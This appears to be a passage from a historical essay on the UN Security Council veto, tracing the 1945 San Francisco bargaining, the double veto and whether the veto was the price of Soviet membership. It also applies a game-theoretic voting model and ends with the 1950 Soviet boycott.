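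On 3 June Halifax told the Commonwealth delegations about the deadlock, and the Australians reported his account in a second cable, *Forde and Evatt to Chifley* (1945), dated 4 June. He had cabled London that the conference had three options. It could stop, which might mean having no organization. It could write free discussion into the text, which the committee would certainly approve, but the Soviet Union might then refuse to sign. Or it could finish the Charter and perhaps sign it on condition that it not take effect until the five powers agreed about the veto. Halifax recommended the third option but admitted that it might leave the organization stillborn.

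The Commonwealth delegates thought a Charter that let one power prevent the "bare consideration" of a dispute would be almost meaningless. No country had been able to stop the League Council from hearing a case. Even so, they agreed to avoid any step that might drive the Soviet Union out, including an early committee vote that they expected to win. Evatt also blamed the British government, because he thought a clearer stand in May might have influenced Moscow before it committed itself.

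*Memorandum by Mr. Robert W. Hartley of the United States Delegation* (Hartley, 1945) records Stettinius's attempt to persuade Gromyko on 4 June. Gromyko argued that discussion was the first link in a chain of events that could end in war, and that the powers therefore had to be unanimous from the start. He said a permanent member would veto a discussion only in rare cases, when the discussion itself would damage the organization. Stettinius read out the explanation of the formula that he had given at Yalta, with its promise of full and free discussion. Gromyko answered that this was an interpretation of the Yalta decision, not the decision itself. When Stettinius said their difference seemed such a little thing, Gromyko asked why the Americans did not then accept the Soviet reading.

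The negotiators tested the two readings of the voting rule on an imaginary dispute between Mexico and Honduras over fishing rights. The Soviet side said the Council would have to vote before discussing it, if only to put it on the agenda, so the question was whether the veto applied to that vote. Pasvolsky insisted that no vote was necessary, because the Council could not judge a situation before hearing about it. But he conceded that the Council might vote to stop a discussion that was making matters worse, and that the veto would apply to that vote. Sergei Golunsky of the Soviet delegation noticed the oddity that one power could not prevent a discussion from starting but could keep it going against the wishes of all the others.

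The Soviet case was reasonable on the wording alone, because the Dumbarton Oaks proposals did not list the decision to take up a dispute among procedural matters. Evatt had read the text the same way. The American case was stronger on the history, because Molotov had accepted the formula at Yalta the day after hearing Stettinius explain it.

Harry Hopkins was already in Moscow, where Truman had sent him chiefly to talk about Poland. Bohlen's record of Hopkins's first meeting with Stalin, on 26 May, *Memorandum by the Assistant to the Secretary of State* (1945), does not include the veto among the subjects discussed. Hopkins did ask Molotov whether he had recovered from the battle of San Francisco, and Molotov said he recalled no battle, merely arguments. Stettinius now asked Hopkins and the American ambassador, Averell Harriman, to raise the veto with Stalin. In *The Acting Secretary of State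 to the Ambassador in the Soviet Union* (1945), he pointed them to the two paragraphs of his Yalta statement that promised every country a fair hearing.

Hopkins raised the veto at his sixth meeting with Stalin, on 6 June. According to James, Stalin interrupted to ask Molotov in Russian what the issue was, and Molotov defended requiring unanimity even for discussion. Stalin called it "an insignificant matter" and said they should accept the American position. The next afternoon, Gromyko told the other delegations that his government agreed.

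James suspects that Stalin was pretending not to know about the dispute, and suggests that he could be generous because he had got his way on Poland. That may be so, but the concession also fits his remark at Yalta that he cared about decisions, not discussions. A veto on discussion in the Council would not have stopped other countries from denouncing the Soviet Union in the Assembly. He would have risked the whole organization by holding out for a power of little practical use. Stettinius later wrote that if Stalin had backed Molotov, the San Francisco conference would not have produced a United Nations.

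### The four-power statement

Once the Soviet Union had dropped its objection, the sponsors could answer the smaller states. They issued a joint statement dated 7 June, which the Official News Service sent to newspapers in *Voting Procedure*. Apart from a specific reply to Question 19, the statement gave general principles instead of answering the 23 questions individually.

The sponsors promised that no single member could stop the Council from considering and discussing a dispute or hearing the parties. Any seven votes would also be enough for matters such as rules of procedure, the time and place of meetings, and invitations to states outside the Council. Other decisions, they said, might start a "chain of events" that could eventually require the Council to use force. In their view, the chain began when the Council decided to investigate a dispute, call on the parties to settle it or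 make recommendations, and from then on the permanent members had to be unanimous.

The table shows whether a permanent member that is not a party to the dispute has a veto under this outcome and under the earlier positions.

| Council decision | Cadogan, 17 May | Soviet Union, 1 June | Four-power statement, 7 June | Australian amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discuss a dispute | No veto | Veto | No veto | No veto |
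| Investigate it | No veto | Veto | Veto | No veto |
| Recommend a way to settle it | Veto | Veto | Veto | No veto |
| Order sanctions or force | Veto | Veto | Veto | Veto |

In the statement, the sponsors also defended the formula by comparing it with the League's rules. They said each member of the League Council could usually block a decision, so the permanent members were keeping an old right while the others gave theirs up. They added that the five great powers could not act alone. They needed seven votes, so at least two of the six elected members had to agree with them, and any five elected members voting together could defeat a proposal. This is true, but the elected members' blocking power was much weaker, because five of them had to agree to do what one permanent member could do alone.

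### Testing the chain of events on a border dispute

Suppose two small countries claim the same valley, and one of them is an ally of a permanent member of the Security Council. The other complains to the Council, which hears both sides, and the permanent member cannot veto the hearing. Someone then proposes sending a commission to the border to investigate the shooting. Ten members vote for the proposal, but the permanent member blocks it by voting against it.

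The sponsors justified this veto by arguing that sending investigators and calling witnesses could inflame the situation. If the commission reported that the dispute endangered peace, the Council would have to take further steps, and might eventually be unable to withdraw without failing in its duty. A permanent member that had allowed the inquiry could then find itself committed to sanctions or a war.

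This argument is weak because the Council votes again at every step. After the commission reports, the Council has to decide whether the dispute is a danger to peace, then what to recommend, then whether a refusal to comply threatens the peace, and then whether to impose sanctions. The permanent member can veto any of these decisions, so it can keep out of the war without stopping the inquiry. Vandenberg had made this point in the American delegation, saying that a chain of events may begin but does not always have to finish. John Foster Dulles, an adviser to the delegation, replied that an investigation would not always lead to force but sometimes might. Fraser had told Dulles that, after recent changes to the draft, the Council was no longer obliged to take further steps after an investigation. That would have weakened the argument further, but Pasvolsky thought Fraser had misread the changes.

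A better defence of the early veto, though the sponsors did not put it this way, is that once a commission has published evidence that a permanent member's friend started the shooting, the member can still legally veto the next resolution but will find it embarrassing to do so. Stalin's remarks at Yalta about world opinion showed that great powers do care about such embarrassment. But avoiding embarrassment is a much weaker justification than avoiding war, and it does not explain why two small countries should go without an inquiry that both of them want.

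The abstention rule also weakens the argument that the powers had to be unanimous from the first link of the chain to prevent a clash between a great power and the Council. If the permanent member itself claims the valley, it is a party to the dispute and cannot vote on the inquiry, so the Council can send the commission to the border against that member's will. A clash is more likely here than in a quarrel between two small states, so this is where the powers would have needed unanimity most. Yet the sponsors were content to rely on the later veto over enforcement action in this case, and they could have done the same in other disputes.

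In December 1946 the Council voted unanimously to send a commission to investigate fighting along Greece's northern frontier, where Greece accused its communist neighbours of helping rebels. Voting for the inquiry did not prevent the Soviet Union from vetoing the resulting proposals in 1947.

### Question 19 and the double veto

The sponsors' reply to Question 19 also gave the permanent members a veto over whether a matter was procedural. The sponsors said that the Charter itself showed which matters were procedural, so important disagreements were unlikely. If one did arise, the Council would have to settle it by a vote in which all the permanent members agreed.

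The double veto was possible because the veto applied to the preliminary question of whether a matter was procedural. For example, seven members might want to set up a subcommittee to collect evidence and say that this is a procedural matter. A permanent member could disagree, ask for a vote on that question, and vote no. The proposal would then count as substantive, and the permanent member could veto it. Any permanent member could thus decide, within limits, which matters were procedural and therefore exempt from the veto.

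The Soviet Union used the double veto over Spain in 1946, the Greek frontier in 1947 and, in 1948, a proposed subcommittee to hear evidence about the communist takeover in Czechoslovakia. But the double veto had limits. The United Nations' *Article 27*, a study of the Council's practice up to 1954, lists fifteen votes in which the Council put an item on its agenda over a permanent member's opposition without anyone claiming that the veto applied. Stalin's concession on free discussion therefore held. In September 1950 Nationalist China tried to use a double veto to keep out a representative of the communist government in Beijing, but the Council's president ruled that the invitation was procedural. James reports that the Council has not voted on such a preliminary question since 1959.

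Members also disagreed about how far the statement bound them, since it was never part of the Charter. Representative Sol Bloom had raised the question in the American delegation on 26 May. Stettinius told him that the statement would bind the United States permanently, but Bloom doubted that it could bind anyone except the four governments that made it.

James remarks that he might have advised the smaller states not to ask Question 19 without knowing the answer. Charles Webster, a British participant, went further and suggested that the smaller states' many attacks on the veto had encouraged the great powers to assert it more strongly. There is some evidence for this. On 17 May Cadogan thought the Council could investigate a dispute without great-power unanimity, but three weeks later his government signed a statement to the contrary. However, Cadogan had given only a personal opinion,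 and Moscow had never shared it. Without the questions, the Council would probably have had the same argument after the Charter was in force.

### The votes in committee

The statement disappointed the smaller states, and Evatt pressed on with his amendment. Connally answered for the United States. By his own account, he told the delegates that they could go home and say they had defeated the veto, but they would also have to say, "We tore up the charter!" He said he then tore up a copy of the draft, threw the scraps on the table and glared at the delegates one after another.

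The amendment lost by 10 votes to 20, with 15 abstentions and five delegations absent. New Zealand, the Netherlands, Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Cuba voted with Australia, while Belgium, Canada and India were among the abstainers. Evatt sent the news home at 1.15 a.m. on 13 June, minutes after the vote (Evatt (1945), in *Evatt to Chifley*). He called the result remarkable evidence that the conference agreed with him. That was an optimistic reading of a defeat, but the abstentions gave it some support, since several of those delegations had spoken for his position. Counting Australia, fifteen delegations had taken his side on 17 May, and at least six of them did not vote for the amendment.

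The committee then approved the Yalta formula by 30 votes to 2, with Colombia and Cuba against and again 15 abstentions. The conference records indicate that this vote took place on 13 June, not on 20 June as James states. His footnote cites the committee's nineteenth meeting, and the official index (United Nations, 1955) dates the seventeenth to 11 June and the twentieth to 13 June. The index shows that the meeting on 20 June was of the larger Commission III, to which the committee reported. Evatt's amendment failed in the early hours of 13 June, and the committee would have dealt with it before the text it was meant to change, so the formula must have passed later that day. Accounts that date the amendment to 12 June are probably using the date on which the evening session began.

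The abstentions mattered more than the lopsided result suggests. The conference needed two-thirds of the votes cast to adopt a text. If all 15 abstainers had voted against the formula, it would have failed with 30 votes out of 47, or 64 per cent. Evatt's amendment would have fallen short even if every abstainer had supported it, with 25 votes out of 45. The smaller states could therefore have blocked the great powers' rule but lacked the votes to replace it with their own, and they knew that blocking it might mean having no organization.

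Rockefeller told his colleagues in May that he thought he could get all the Latin American votes for the formula. When the General Assembly debated the veto in 1946, several Latin American delegates resented the charge that they had let the article pass by abstaining under pressure, according to an account held by the National Library of New Zealand.

### What the smaller states gained

Evatt won none of his amendments to the veto itself. The smaller states did get a promise of open discussion in the Council, but mainly because of Hopkins and Stalin, and the other four permanent members had wanted it anyway. The smaller states themselves contributed by asking the questions that brought the Soviet reading into the open before anyone signed the Charter.

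The smaller states also won a small concession on amending the Charter. Evatt wanted a conference to review it in its fifth year. The State Department's *Minutes of the Sixteenth Five-Power Informal Consultative Meeting on Proposed Amendments* (1945) record that the great powers discussed a milder offer on 6 June, the day Hopkins saw Stalin. If no conference had met before the Assembly's tenth annual meeting, the Assembly would consider calling one at that meeting. Gromyko objected that this would make the Charter look temporary. The clause went in anyway, but every permanent member still had to ratify any change a review conference proposed.

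Latin American countries, with Australian support, also objected to the veto's effect on regional defence. Under the Dumbarton Oaks proposals, a regional alliance could not use force without the Council's permission, so one permanent member could block neighbours from helping each other against an attack. The British delegation drafted Article 51 in response. It allows states to defend themselves, alone or together, until the Council has taken the necessary measures.

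The largest gain was in the General Assembly, which the great powers had meant to confine to general principles. Evatt first proposed letting it discuss any matter affecting international relations. Pasvolsky feared that this would let the Assembly interfere in its members' internal affairs, for instance by pressing the United States to maintain full employment. Vandenberg warned on 26 May that he would be outvoted, probably with only five votes against the proposal. Evatt then limited the proposal to matters within the scope of the Charter, which barred the UN from intervening in domestic affairs. Dee describes how Evatt overcame the remaining Soviet resistance by presenting three versions of the wording and demanding that the great powers accept one.

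The agreed text, quoted in *The San Francisco Conference* (2020), lets the Assembly discuss "any questions or matters within the scope of the Charter" and make recommendations on them to governments or the Council. The Assembly may not make recommendations on a dispute the Council is already handling unless the Council asks it to. Evatt had wanted the Assembly to be able to take over such a dispute if three-quarters of its members thought the Council had stopped doing its job, but the great powers refused.

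They left a way round this restriction, because the Council could drop a dispute from its list by a procedural vote. It did so with the Greek frontier question on 15 September 1947, immediately after a Soviet double veto, and the Assembly was then free to make its own recommendations.

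## Was the veto the price of Soviet membership?

When the Soviet Union signed the Charter in June 1945, its veto was narrower than the one it had asked for at Dumbarton Oaks, but it could still block sanctions or force against any state, including itself. Many people describe this as the price of its membership. In 2022, just after Russia vetoed Council action on its invasion of Ukraine, Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-research organization, told CNN that Roosevelt could bring in Russia and other powers only by letting them block action against themselves (quoted in James).

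The price of Soviet membership here means the least the Soviet government would have accepted in return for joining. That may be less than Soviet diplomats demanded, because negotiators usually ask for more than they need. It also excludes anything the other powers wanted for themselves. If the United States and Britain intended to have a veto anyway, they gave up nothing by letting the Soviet Union have one too.

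The claim that the veto was the price therefore depends on four premises:

1. The organization needed the Soviet Union as a member.
2. The Soviet Union would have stayed out if it had no veto.
3. It would not have settled for anything weaker than the veto it got.
4. The Western powers would not have adopted a veto if the Soviet Union had not insisted on one.

### Could the others have gone ahead alone?

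In late September 1944, with the talks at Dumbarton Oaks deadlocked, Churchill forwarded Roosevelt a telegram from Jan Smuts, the prime minister of South Africa (*The British Prime Minister (Churchill) to President Roosevelt*). Smuts had at first found the Soviet position on voting absurd but had changed his mind. He thought Moscow was asking whether its allies saw it as an equal or still as "an outlaw and Pariah". He warned that if they founded the organization without the Soviet Union, the Soviet Union would become the centre of a rival group and the world would be heading for a third world war.

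Smuts disliked the unanimity rule but thought the allies could accept it, since at worst it would prevent the organization from acting when it should. He also argued that the rule would restrain the Soviet Union by preventing it from doing anything that Britain and the United States disapproved of. This was too hopeful, since a British or American veto could stop the Soviet Union from acting through the Council but not from acting on its own.

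American officials were just as reluctant to do without Moscow. *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Stettinius) to President Roosevelt*, dated 21 September, listed seven questions that the American delegation had considered about adjourning without agreement, including whether it would harm military co-operation with the Soviet Union and whether the delay would strengthen isolationists at home. The list did not include whether to found the organization without the Soviet Union.

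The Roosevelt administration also came to need an agreement for domestic reasons. Campbell (1973) writes in *Masquerade Peace* that after Yalta, American leaders thought abandoning their plans for the UN would be too politically damaging, because they would have had to tell the public that each great power was pursuing its own political and territorial aims.

An organization without the Soviet Union could still have settled some quarrels between small states, as the League had done for Sweden and Finland without the United States. But it could not have held down Germany and Japan and kept the victors together, which was mainly what Roosevelt and Stalin wanted. James thinks any United Nations would have needed at least three vetoes, for the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. Senator Connally came close to saying the same at San Francisco, when he lost patience with the smaller states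 and told them the United States could simply make an alliance with Britain and Russia "and be done with it".

### Would Moscow have stayed out?

Soviet diplomats came closest to an ultimatum at Dumbarton Oaks. Dolff (2010) traces the talks through Soviet and American records in *The Creation of the United Nations Organization*. On 13 September, Gromyko told the other delegations that the Soviet position on voting was final. His colleague A. A. Sobolev added that giving up unanimity would substantially change relations among the Allies, which Dolff reads as a vague threat to the alliance. On 27 September, the day before his delegation left, Gromyko said that any conference to found the organization would depend on Britain and the United States accepting the Soviet veto and seats for the Soviet republics.

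Stalin was less explicit. In his telegram of 14 September he suggested that other nations "weigh the consequences" of disunity among the leading powers, but he did not say that the Soviet Union would stay out.

Soviet internal papers are better evidence than statements made in the negotiations, because they were not written to impress foreign governments. Litvinov advised Molotov on 1 September to hold firm on voting, and the delegation's confidential instructions ranked unanimity among the most important issues. The demand was clearly sincere, but instructions to insist on it are a poor guide to what Stalin would have done if Roosevelt had refused.

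On 27 September, Gromyko made the founding conference conditional on both the veto and seats for the Soviet republics, but at Yalta his government settled for two extra seats after asking for sixteen. Since it had been willing to bargain over the seats, it may have been willing to bargain over the veto too.

The Americans and British made similar threats. According to a State Department record of the talks, Stettinius warned Gromyko that the whole project might be in danger if they could not agree on the abstention rule. Cadogan said that under the Soviet rule none of the British dominions would join, and probably few other small states. Gromyko replied that small states wanted peace and would accept special powers for the countries that had to keep it. He was mostly right. The rule adopted in 1945 was narrower than the one Cadogan warned about, but it still let a great power veto enforcement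 action against itself, and the dominions and the other small states signed the Charter.

Moscow's record with other organizations is mixed. In 1941 the British government set up an inter-Allied committee to estimate what Europe would need after the war. The Soviet government objected to British control and never sent a representative. In 1943 it joined the relief agency UNRRA, although it had pushed for unanimous voting there and mostly lost. It had also joined the League in 1934, under rules that gave it no vote on its own expulsion. But the committee and UNRRA could not coerce anyone, and the League's expulsion of the Soviet Union in 1939 had made Moscow much less willing to accept such rules again.

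Scholars also disagree about what Stalin wanted from the organization. The political scientist Alexander Dallin wrote in 1962 that Stalin thought it unimportant and joined mainly to avoid the stigma of staying out and to keep it from being used against the Soviet Union. Dolff argues that this underrates Soviet interest. He writes that Stalin valued the organization as protection against a revived Germany and as proof that the Soviet Union was now a leading power, although Stalin also relied on buffer states in eastern Europe.

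If Dallin is right, the Soviet Union needed a veto. Without one, it could be outvoted on sanctions and would have to obey the decision, so joining would not have stopped a hostile majority. Given Stalin's fear of a hostile capitalist majority, Dolff's reading also supports this conclusion, though less strongly. Moscow probably would have stayed out of a council that could impose sanctions on it by majority vote.

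We can't prove that the veto was the price of Soviet membership, because nobody offered Stalin a council without one. In September 1944 the Press Association's *Hitch at Conference* relayed a New York Times report that contrasted the Soviet demand with the veto the British and American proposals already gave the great powers. All the Soviet threats that autumn were about whether a power could use this veto in disputes it was involved in.

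### How much less Moscow would accept

According to Stettinius's record, the Soviet Union demanded a veto in September 1944 over all non-procedural matters, including whether the Council could consider a dispute at all. In February 1945 Stalin gave up a vote on the peaceful settlement of disputes to which the Soviet Union was a party, and in June he gave up a veto over discussion, so the Soviets accepted a narrower veto than they had demanded.

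The retreats also show that a Soviet refusal is weak evidence of the least Moscow would have accepted, since Stalin accepted a formula he had just refused. His acceptance shows that the veto in the Charter was enough to bring him in, but not whether he would have joined for less.

An early hint of flexibility came on 11 January 1945, when Gromyko had a long and friendly talk in Russian with Pasvolsky. *Memorandum by the Special Assistant to the Secretary of State (Pasvolsky)* records that Gromyko began with the official position that even the first decision, whether a dispute might threaten the peace, was so important that a split over it would damage great-power unity. Pasvolsky answered that no voting rule could prevent a split, because the powers could still disagree in public even if a veto stopped the Council from deciding.

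Gromyko then offered what he said was a personal idea, that the Council could discuss any matter freely, even one involving a great power, as long as its decisions still required unanimity. Pasvolsky asked why he would not go one step further and accept the American rule. Gromyko still thought the Americans were exaggerating the point, but said he would consider it. Less than five months later, at San Francisco, he defended on Moscow's orders a veto over discussion that he had privately been ready to give up.

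The Americans never asked Stalin whether he would accept Evatt's plan to remove the veto from peaceful settlement. He might have agreed, since he had said at Yalta that he cared about decisions, and Council recommendations were not binding. But Litvinov's commission had wanted the organization to stay out of disputes that did not threaten the general peace, and a veto was the obvious way to keep it out.

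He was much less likely to give up the veto over enforcement action against the Soviet Union itself. He still resented the 1939 expulsion, and he had new territory to protect. Time's *Week of Oct. 4, 1944* reported that the Soviet government was insisting on a veto even for an aggressor "with an eye toward the Baltic states", which it had annexed in 1940. *Western Powers and Russia* (1944), in New Zealand's Southland Times, explained that Moscow did not want the Baltic states or Poland to be able to appeal to the new organization for land it considered Soviet. The newspaper reported that, in the Soviet view, the United States should no more ask Russia to give up the Baltic states than Russia should ask the United States to return Texas to Mexico.

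In December 1944 Roosevelt dropped the American objection to letting permanent members veto enforcement action in their own disputes, so Stalin never had to choose between giving up that veto and staying out of the United Nations. The nearest later test was the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy with no veto over penalties, which Moscow rejected. The most likely condition for Soviet membership was therefore a veto over enforcement action, including in the Soviet Union's own disputes.

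### What Washington wanted for itself

American planners had considered a veto before they saw any Soviet draft. James describes a plan that Cordell Hull, then secretary of state, sent Roosevelt on 29 December 1943. It allowed the Council to decide on disputes and the use of force by either a three-quarters vote or the unanimous agreement of the four permanent members. In both cases a party to the dispute would abstain. Boris Shtein had proposed great-power unanimity to Litvinov's commission only thirteen days earlier. Both papers were internal, so the two governments seem to have arrived at a great-power veto separately.

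On 18 July 1944, more than three weeks before the Soviet memorandum, the Americans presented a draft that adopted great-power unanimity. They may have been anticipating Soviet wishes, since Moscow had argued for unanimity in the UNRRA negotiations, but they also had to consider the Senate.

A veto over enforcement action answered the Senate's main objection to the League, because the Council could not order American troops to fight without American consent. Connally argued at San Francisco that the United States would have to supply most of the resources and manpower and should therefore keep the right to refuse. Vandenberg was "thrilled" that the veto was "so conservative from a nationalist standpoint". Truman wrote in his memoirs that all his civil and military experts had favoured the veto, and that without it "no arrangement would have passed the Senate". On 28 July 1945 the Senate approved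 the Charter by 89 votes to 2. Henry Cabot Lodge Jr. said his grandfather, the senator who had led the fight against the League, would have approved of this treaty.

James uses these statements to show that American politicians were enthusiastic about the veto. He is right about the veto over the use of force, but they were less enthusiastic about its other uses, and Vandenberg had accepted the veto over peaceful settlement only reluctantly. Truman's recollection was also oversimplified. According to Dolff, Stettinius told Gromyko at Dumbarton Oaks that the Joint Chiefs of Staff firmly supported the abstention rule, so the military experts had not always wanted a veto for a power accused of aggression.

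The Senate vote is weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows that senators would accept a Charter with a veto but they never voted on one without it. Roosevelt had even used the Senate to argue for limiting the veto. In September 1944 he warned Stalin that he would have real trouble there if a great power could vote in its own case. Ten months later the Senate almost unanimously approved a Charter that let a great power do that in decisions on sanctions and force. Either Roosevelt had misjudged the Senate or he had exaggerated to persuade Stalin.

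Roosevelt also had doubts. On 8 January 1945 he told his advisers that he was "still worrying" about what would happen if the United States had a controversy with Mexico and the Council took it up without an American vote. Under his own December formula, the United States would lose its vote in such a dispute only on peaceful settlement, the same vote that Stalin was refusing to give up. Stalin had much the same worry about the Council interfering over Poland and the Baltic states.

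Some of his officials were not worried. Pasvolsky had argued at Dumbarton Oaks that the United States would never use force on its own and so would never need a veto in disputes to which it was a party. He said that refusing to listen to the Council in a dispute would practically mean the United States was ready to go to war with the rest of the world. This was easier for an American to say because, as James points out, Washington expected to have many friends on the Council. Such a veto was useful to the United States but much more important to the Soviet Union.

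### Stalin's veto, America's veto or both

Historians and journalists have attributed the veto to different governments. Jennifer Trahan writes that the United States and Britain had qualms about Stalin's approach but eventually accepted it. Edward Epstein argued in the San Francisco Chronicle in 1995 that the veto was "mainly an American invention", which people later blamed on Stalin because the Soviet Union used it so often. Epstein attributed it to the Senate, which wanted to be sure the UN could not make the United States use force without its approval.

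James rejects both versions and attributes the veto to "multiple parentage". He argues that the leaders of all four sponsoring powers wanted a veto in nearly all cases, and that the long quarrel was only about abstention. He quotes James Reston of the New York Times, who wrote in 1946 that both the Soviet government and the American Senate had opposed weakening the veto, and that "no group of nations can withstand such a coalition".

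In *A League of Their Own*, Roberts argues against histories that treat the UN as an Anglo-American creation in which the Soviet Union played a secondary role. He considers it at least as much a Soviet creation. Soviet negotiators gave way on the organization's economic work, its membership and even its name, but never on great-power control of the Council. This is good evidence of what Moscow cared about, but it doesn't show that the other great powers would have designed a council without a veto. Hull's plan and the American draft of July 1944 suggest that they would not have.

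Much of the disagreement disappears when the veto is broken down into its parts, as in this table.

| Power of a permanent member | Soviet Union | United States | Britain | In the Charter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto enforcement action in other states' disputes | For | For, by July 1944 | For | Yes |
| Veto enforcement action in its own dispute | For | Against until December 1944, then for | Against at Dumbarton Oaks, for by January 1945 | Yes |
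| Vote on the peaceful settlement of its own dispute | For until February 1945 | Against, though Roosevelt wavered | Against, though Churchill wavered | No |
| Veto discussion of a dispute | For until June 1945 | Against | Against | No |

Epstein's account fits the first row best, because the Americans would almost certainly have wanted a veto over the use of their own forces whatever Moscow did. Trahan's account fits the second row. In 1943 Under Secretary of State Sumner Welles had said that no power, great or small, could have the right to veto action against itself if it turned to aggression. Roosevelt abandoned that principle only after Stalin rejected it. The right to veto enforcement against oneself was the distinctively Soviet part of the bargain and the only part of the final veto that the Western powers had seriously resisted.

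By Yalta they had stopped resisting. Pasvolsky told Gromyko on 11 January that Washington now accepted unanimity whenever the Council took action. In the same conversation, Gromyko recalled that Cadogan had personally favoured such a compromise at Dumbarton Oaks. James reports that on the evening of 4 February Churchill was inclined to accept the whole Soviet position, including a vote on peaceful settlement, while his foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, argued against him in front of the Americans. Two days later, according to American notes reproduced in the online collection *America at war! (1941–)*, Churchill claimed for Britain "the right by our veto power to stop all further action" against it, the same protection Stalin had demanded.

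## Did the veto keep the Soviet Union in the United Nations?

Soon after joining, the Soviet Union faced the hostile majority its planners had predicted. Early in 1946 the Security Council took up a complaint that Soviet troops were late in leaving northern Iran, and Gromyko walked out in protest. The United States could usually count on the votes of western Europe and Latin America in both the Council and the Assembly. The Soviet Union nevertheless remained a member until it dissolved in 1991.

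Defenders of the veto argue that a state that expects to lose most votes will stay in an organization only if it can block decisions against its vital interests. The Soviet Union expected to be outvoted, and on this account it stayed because the veto gave it that power. Roberts reaches the same conclusion in *A League of Their Own*. He calls it a paradox that a rule meant to foster unity among the great powers let each of them protect itself from the UN, and that this protection stopped Moscow from leaving.

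Stalin made a similar point in June 1946, when he received Trygve Lie, the Norwegian who had become the first UN Secretary-General. Stalin said that the Charter was not a bad document, but that the Americans had forgotten Roosevelt's insight that the powers had to work by unanimity, not by majorities and minorities. Lie answered that he had defended the veto in his speeches as something small countries had to accept in return for peace, but that the Soviet Union should use it with discretion. Stalin agreed that nobody should abuse the veto, but asked what else the British and Americans expected if they used their majority to lord it over the Soviet Union.

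The conversation shows that Stalin saw the veto as his defence against a standing majority, but he did not tell Lie that the Soviet Union would leave without it. The retention argument is weakest at its first step, the general claim that a state that keeps losing votes will stay only if it has a veto.

### Could a member leave?

The argument assumes that the Soviet Union was free to leave. The League's Covenant allowed any member to leave after two years' notice, but the UN Charter does not mention withdrawal. Schwelb (1967), in *Withdrawal from the United Nations the Indonesian Intermezzo*, writes that this omission caused "uncertainty, confusion and controversy".

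The delegates at San Francisco had discussed at length whether members could withdraw. Uruguay wanted to prohibit withdrawal. Others feared that some parliaments would refuse to ratify a treaty that bound their countries forever. The British delegation said that the power to withdraw was implicit in the Charter, so an explicit clause would change nothing. The Soviet government held that the right to withdraw was part of a state's sovereignty, although a Soviet lawyer, Sergei Krylov, sat on a subcommittee that reported unanimously that members should not have that right.

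The conference settled on a declaration outside the Charter, which stated that members had a duty to continue their co-operation but that the organization would not force a state to stay if exceptional circumstances made it feel obliged to leave. Gromyko objected to the wording because it seemed to criticize in advance any state that used its right to withdraw. The Soviet Union therefore entered the UN believing, and having said publicly, that it could legally leave.

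Indonesia is the only state that has tried to leave the United Nations. It announced its withdrawal in January 1965, after its rival Malaysia had won a seat on the Security Council, but changed its mind in September 1966 and returned to the Assembly within days. As Schwelb explains, the UN treated the interval as a period of non-participation, on the theory that Indonesia had remained a member.

### Why a state obeys a vote it has lost

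*Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli 2003; revised version in the *American Economic Review*, 2006) offers a theory of why a veto might matter so much. Most voting models assume that somebody can enforce the result. The economists Maggi and Morelli drop this assumption because no authority stands above sovereign states. In their model, a voting rule works only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that states that lose a vote still find it worthwhile to comply.

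In each period the members consider a new joint action, such as sanctions. Every member receives a benefit *B*, but only if all of them take part. Taking part costs a member either *θL*, which is less than *B*, or *θH*, which is more than *B*. Only members with the lower cost want the action. The members vote, and then each decides whether to take part.

A member that has lost the vote and complies anyway receives *B* and pays *θH*. By refusing it saves the difference, *θH* − *B*. But its refusal ends co-operation, so it gives up whatever it expected to gain from the organization in later periods. If *U* is the average gain per period under the voting rule, and *δ* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a government values the next period compared with the present one, then the future is worth *δU* + *δ*²*U* + *δ*³*U* and so on, which adds up to *U* × *δ*/(1 − *δ*). The member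 complies only if

*θH* − *B* ≤ *U* × *δ*/(1 − *δ*).

Suppose three states decide by majority, with *B* = 1, *θL* = 0.5 and *θH* = 1.5. Each state has an even chance of favouring any given action, independently of the others.

| States in favour | Probability | Average payoff per state if all act | Majority rule | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.5 | Act | Act |
| 2 | 3/8 | 0.167 | Act | Do nothing |
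| 1 | 3/8 | −0.167 | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| 0 | 1/8 | −0.5 | Do nothing | Do nothing |

Multiplying the payoffs by their probabilities gives 0.125 per period under majority rule and 0.0625 under unanimity. Majority rule is twice as valuable, but a state that loses a vote can avoid a loss of 0.5 by refusing to take part. For it to comply, *δ*/(1 − *δ*) must be at least 4, so *δ* must be at least 0.8. If governments are less patient than that, majority rule breaks down. Unanimity is then the best they can do, and it needs no enforcement because no state has to act unwillingly.

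Higher stakes make compliance harder. If the losing state would lose 3 instead of 1.5 on one exceptional issue, it is better off by 2 if it refuses, so it complies only if *δ* is at least 0.94. Maggi and Morelli therefore find that when states are moderately patient, unanimity works best for sensitive issues and majority rule for technical ones. The Charter's distinction between substantive and procedural matters follows the same pattern.

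In their model, Maggi and Morelli assume that no member knows which side it will be on in future votes, so each expects to win often enough to put up with losing. Soviet planners, however, thought they already knew which side they would be on. Suppose that one of the model's three states opposes every action. Under majority rule, the other two will outvote it whenever they both want to act, which happens a quarter of the time, and it loses 0.5 each time. It therefore loses an average of 0.125 per period from the organization and will not comply, however patient it is.

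A veto would raise this state's payoff to zero, the same as it would get outside the organization, so it would have no reason to leave but also no reason to stay. The other two states would gain nothing either, because this state would block every action, so they would have a strong incentive to find a way around the veto.

Maggi and Morelli also consider states of unequal power. A strong state has less to lose if the organization collapses, so the others cannot punish it as severely. They suggest that the best rule may then give a veto only to the strong members, but they call this an initial intuition and do not prove it. A later paper, *Optimal Voting Rules for International Organizations* (2020), uses a similar model and finds that, under some assumptions, the best distribution of voting power resembles the UN's.

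### The boycott of 1950

The Soviet Union stopped using its veto for more than six months in 1950. The communists had won the Chinese civil war the year before, but the defeated Nationalists still held China's seat. Jacob Malik, the Soviet representative on the Council, proposed expelling the Nationalist delegate. When the Council rejected the proposal on 13 January, Malik walked out for the second time that week and announced that he would boycott further meetings, according to *Soviets boycott United Nations Security Council* (2009).

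American officials disagreed about whether the Soviet delegate would come back. A CIA summary of 1 February (CIA, 1950) reported that the American delegation at the UN feared a temporary withdrawal might become permanent. The delegation did not think Chinese representation was a good issue on which to risk that, and it wanted Washington to stop discouraging other members from seating the Chinese communists. John Hickerson, the assistant secretary of state for UN affairs, was less worried. *Cablegram to Canberra* (1950), an Australian diplomatic report, records his opinion that Moscow did not intend to leave and was mainly trying to impress the Chinese people.

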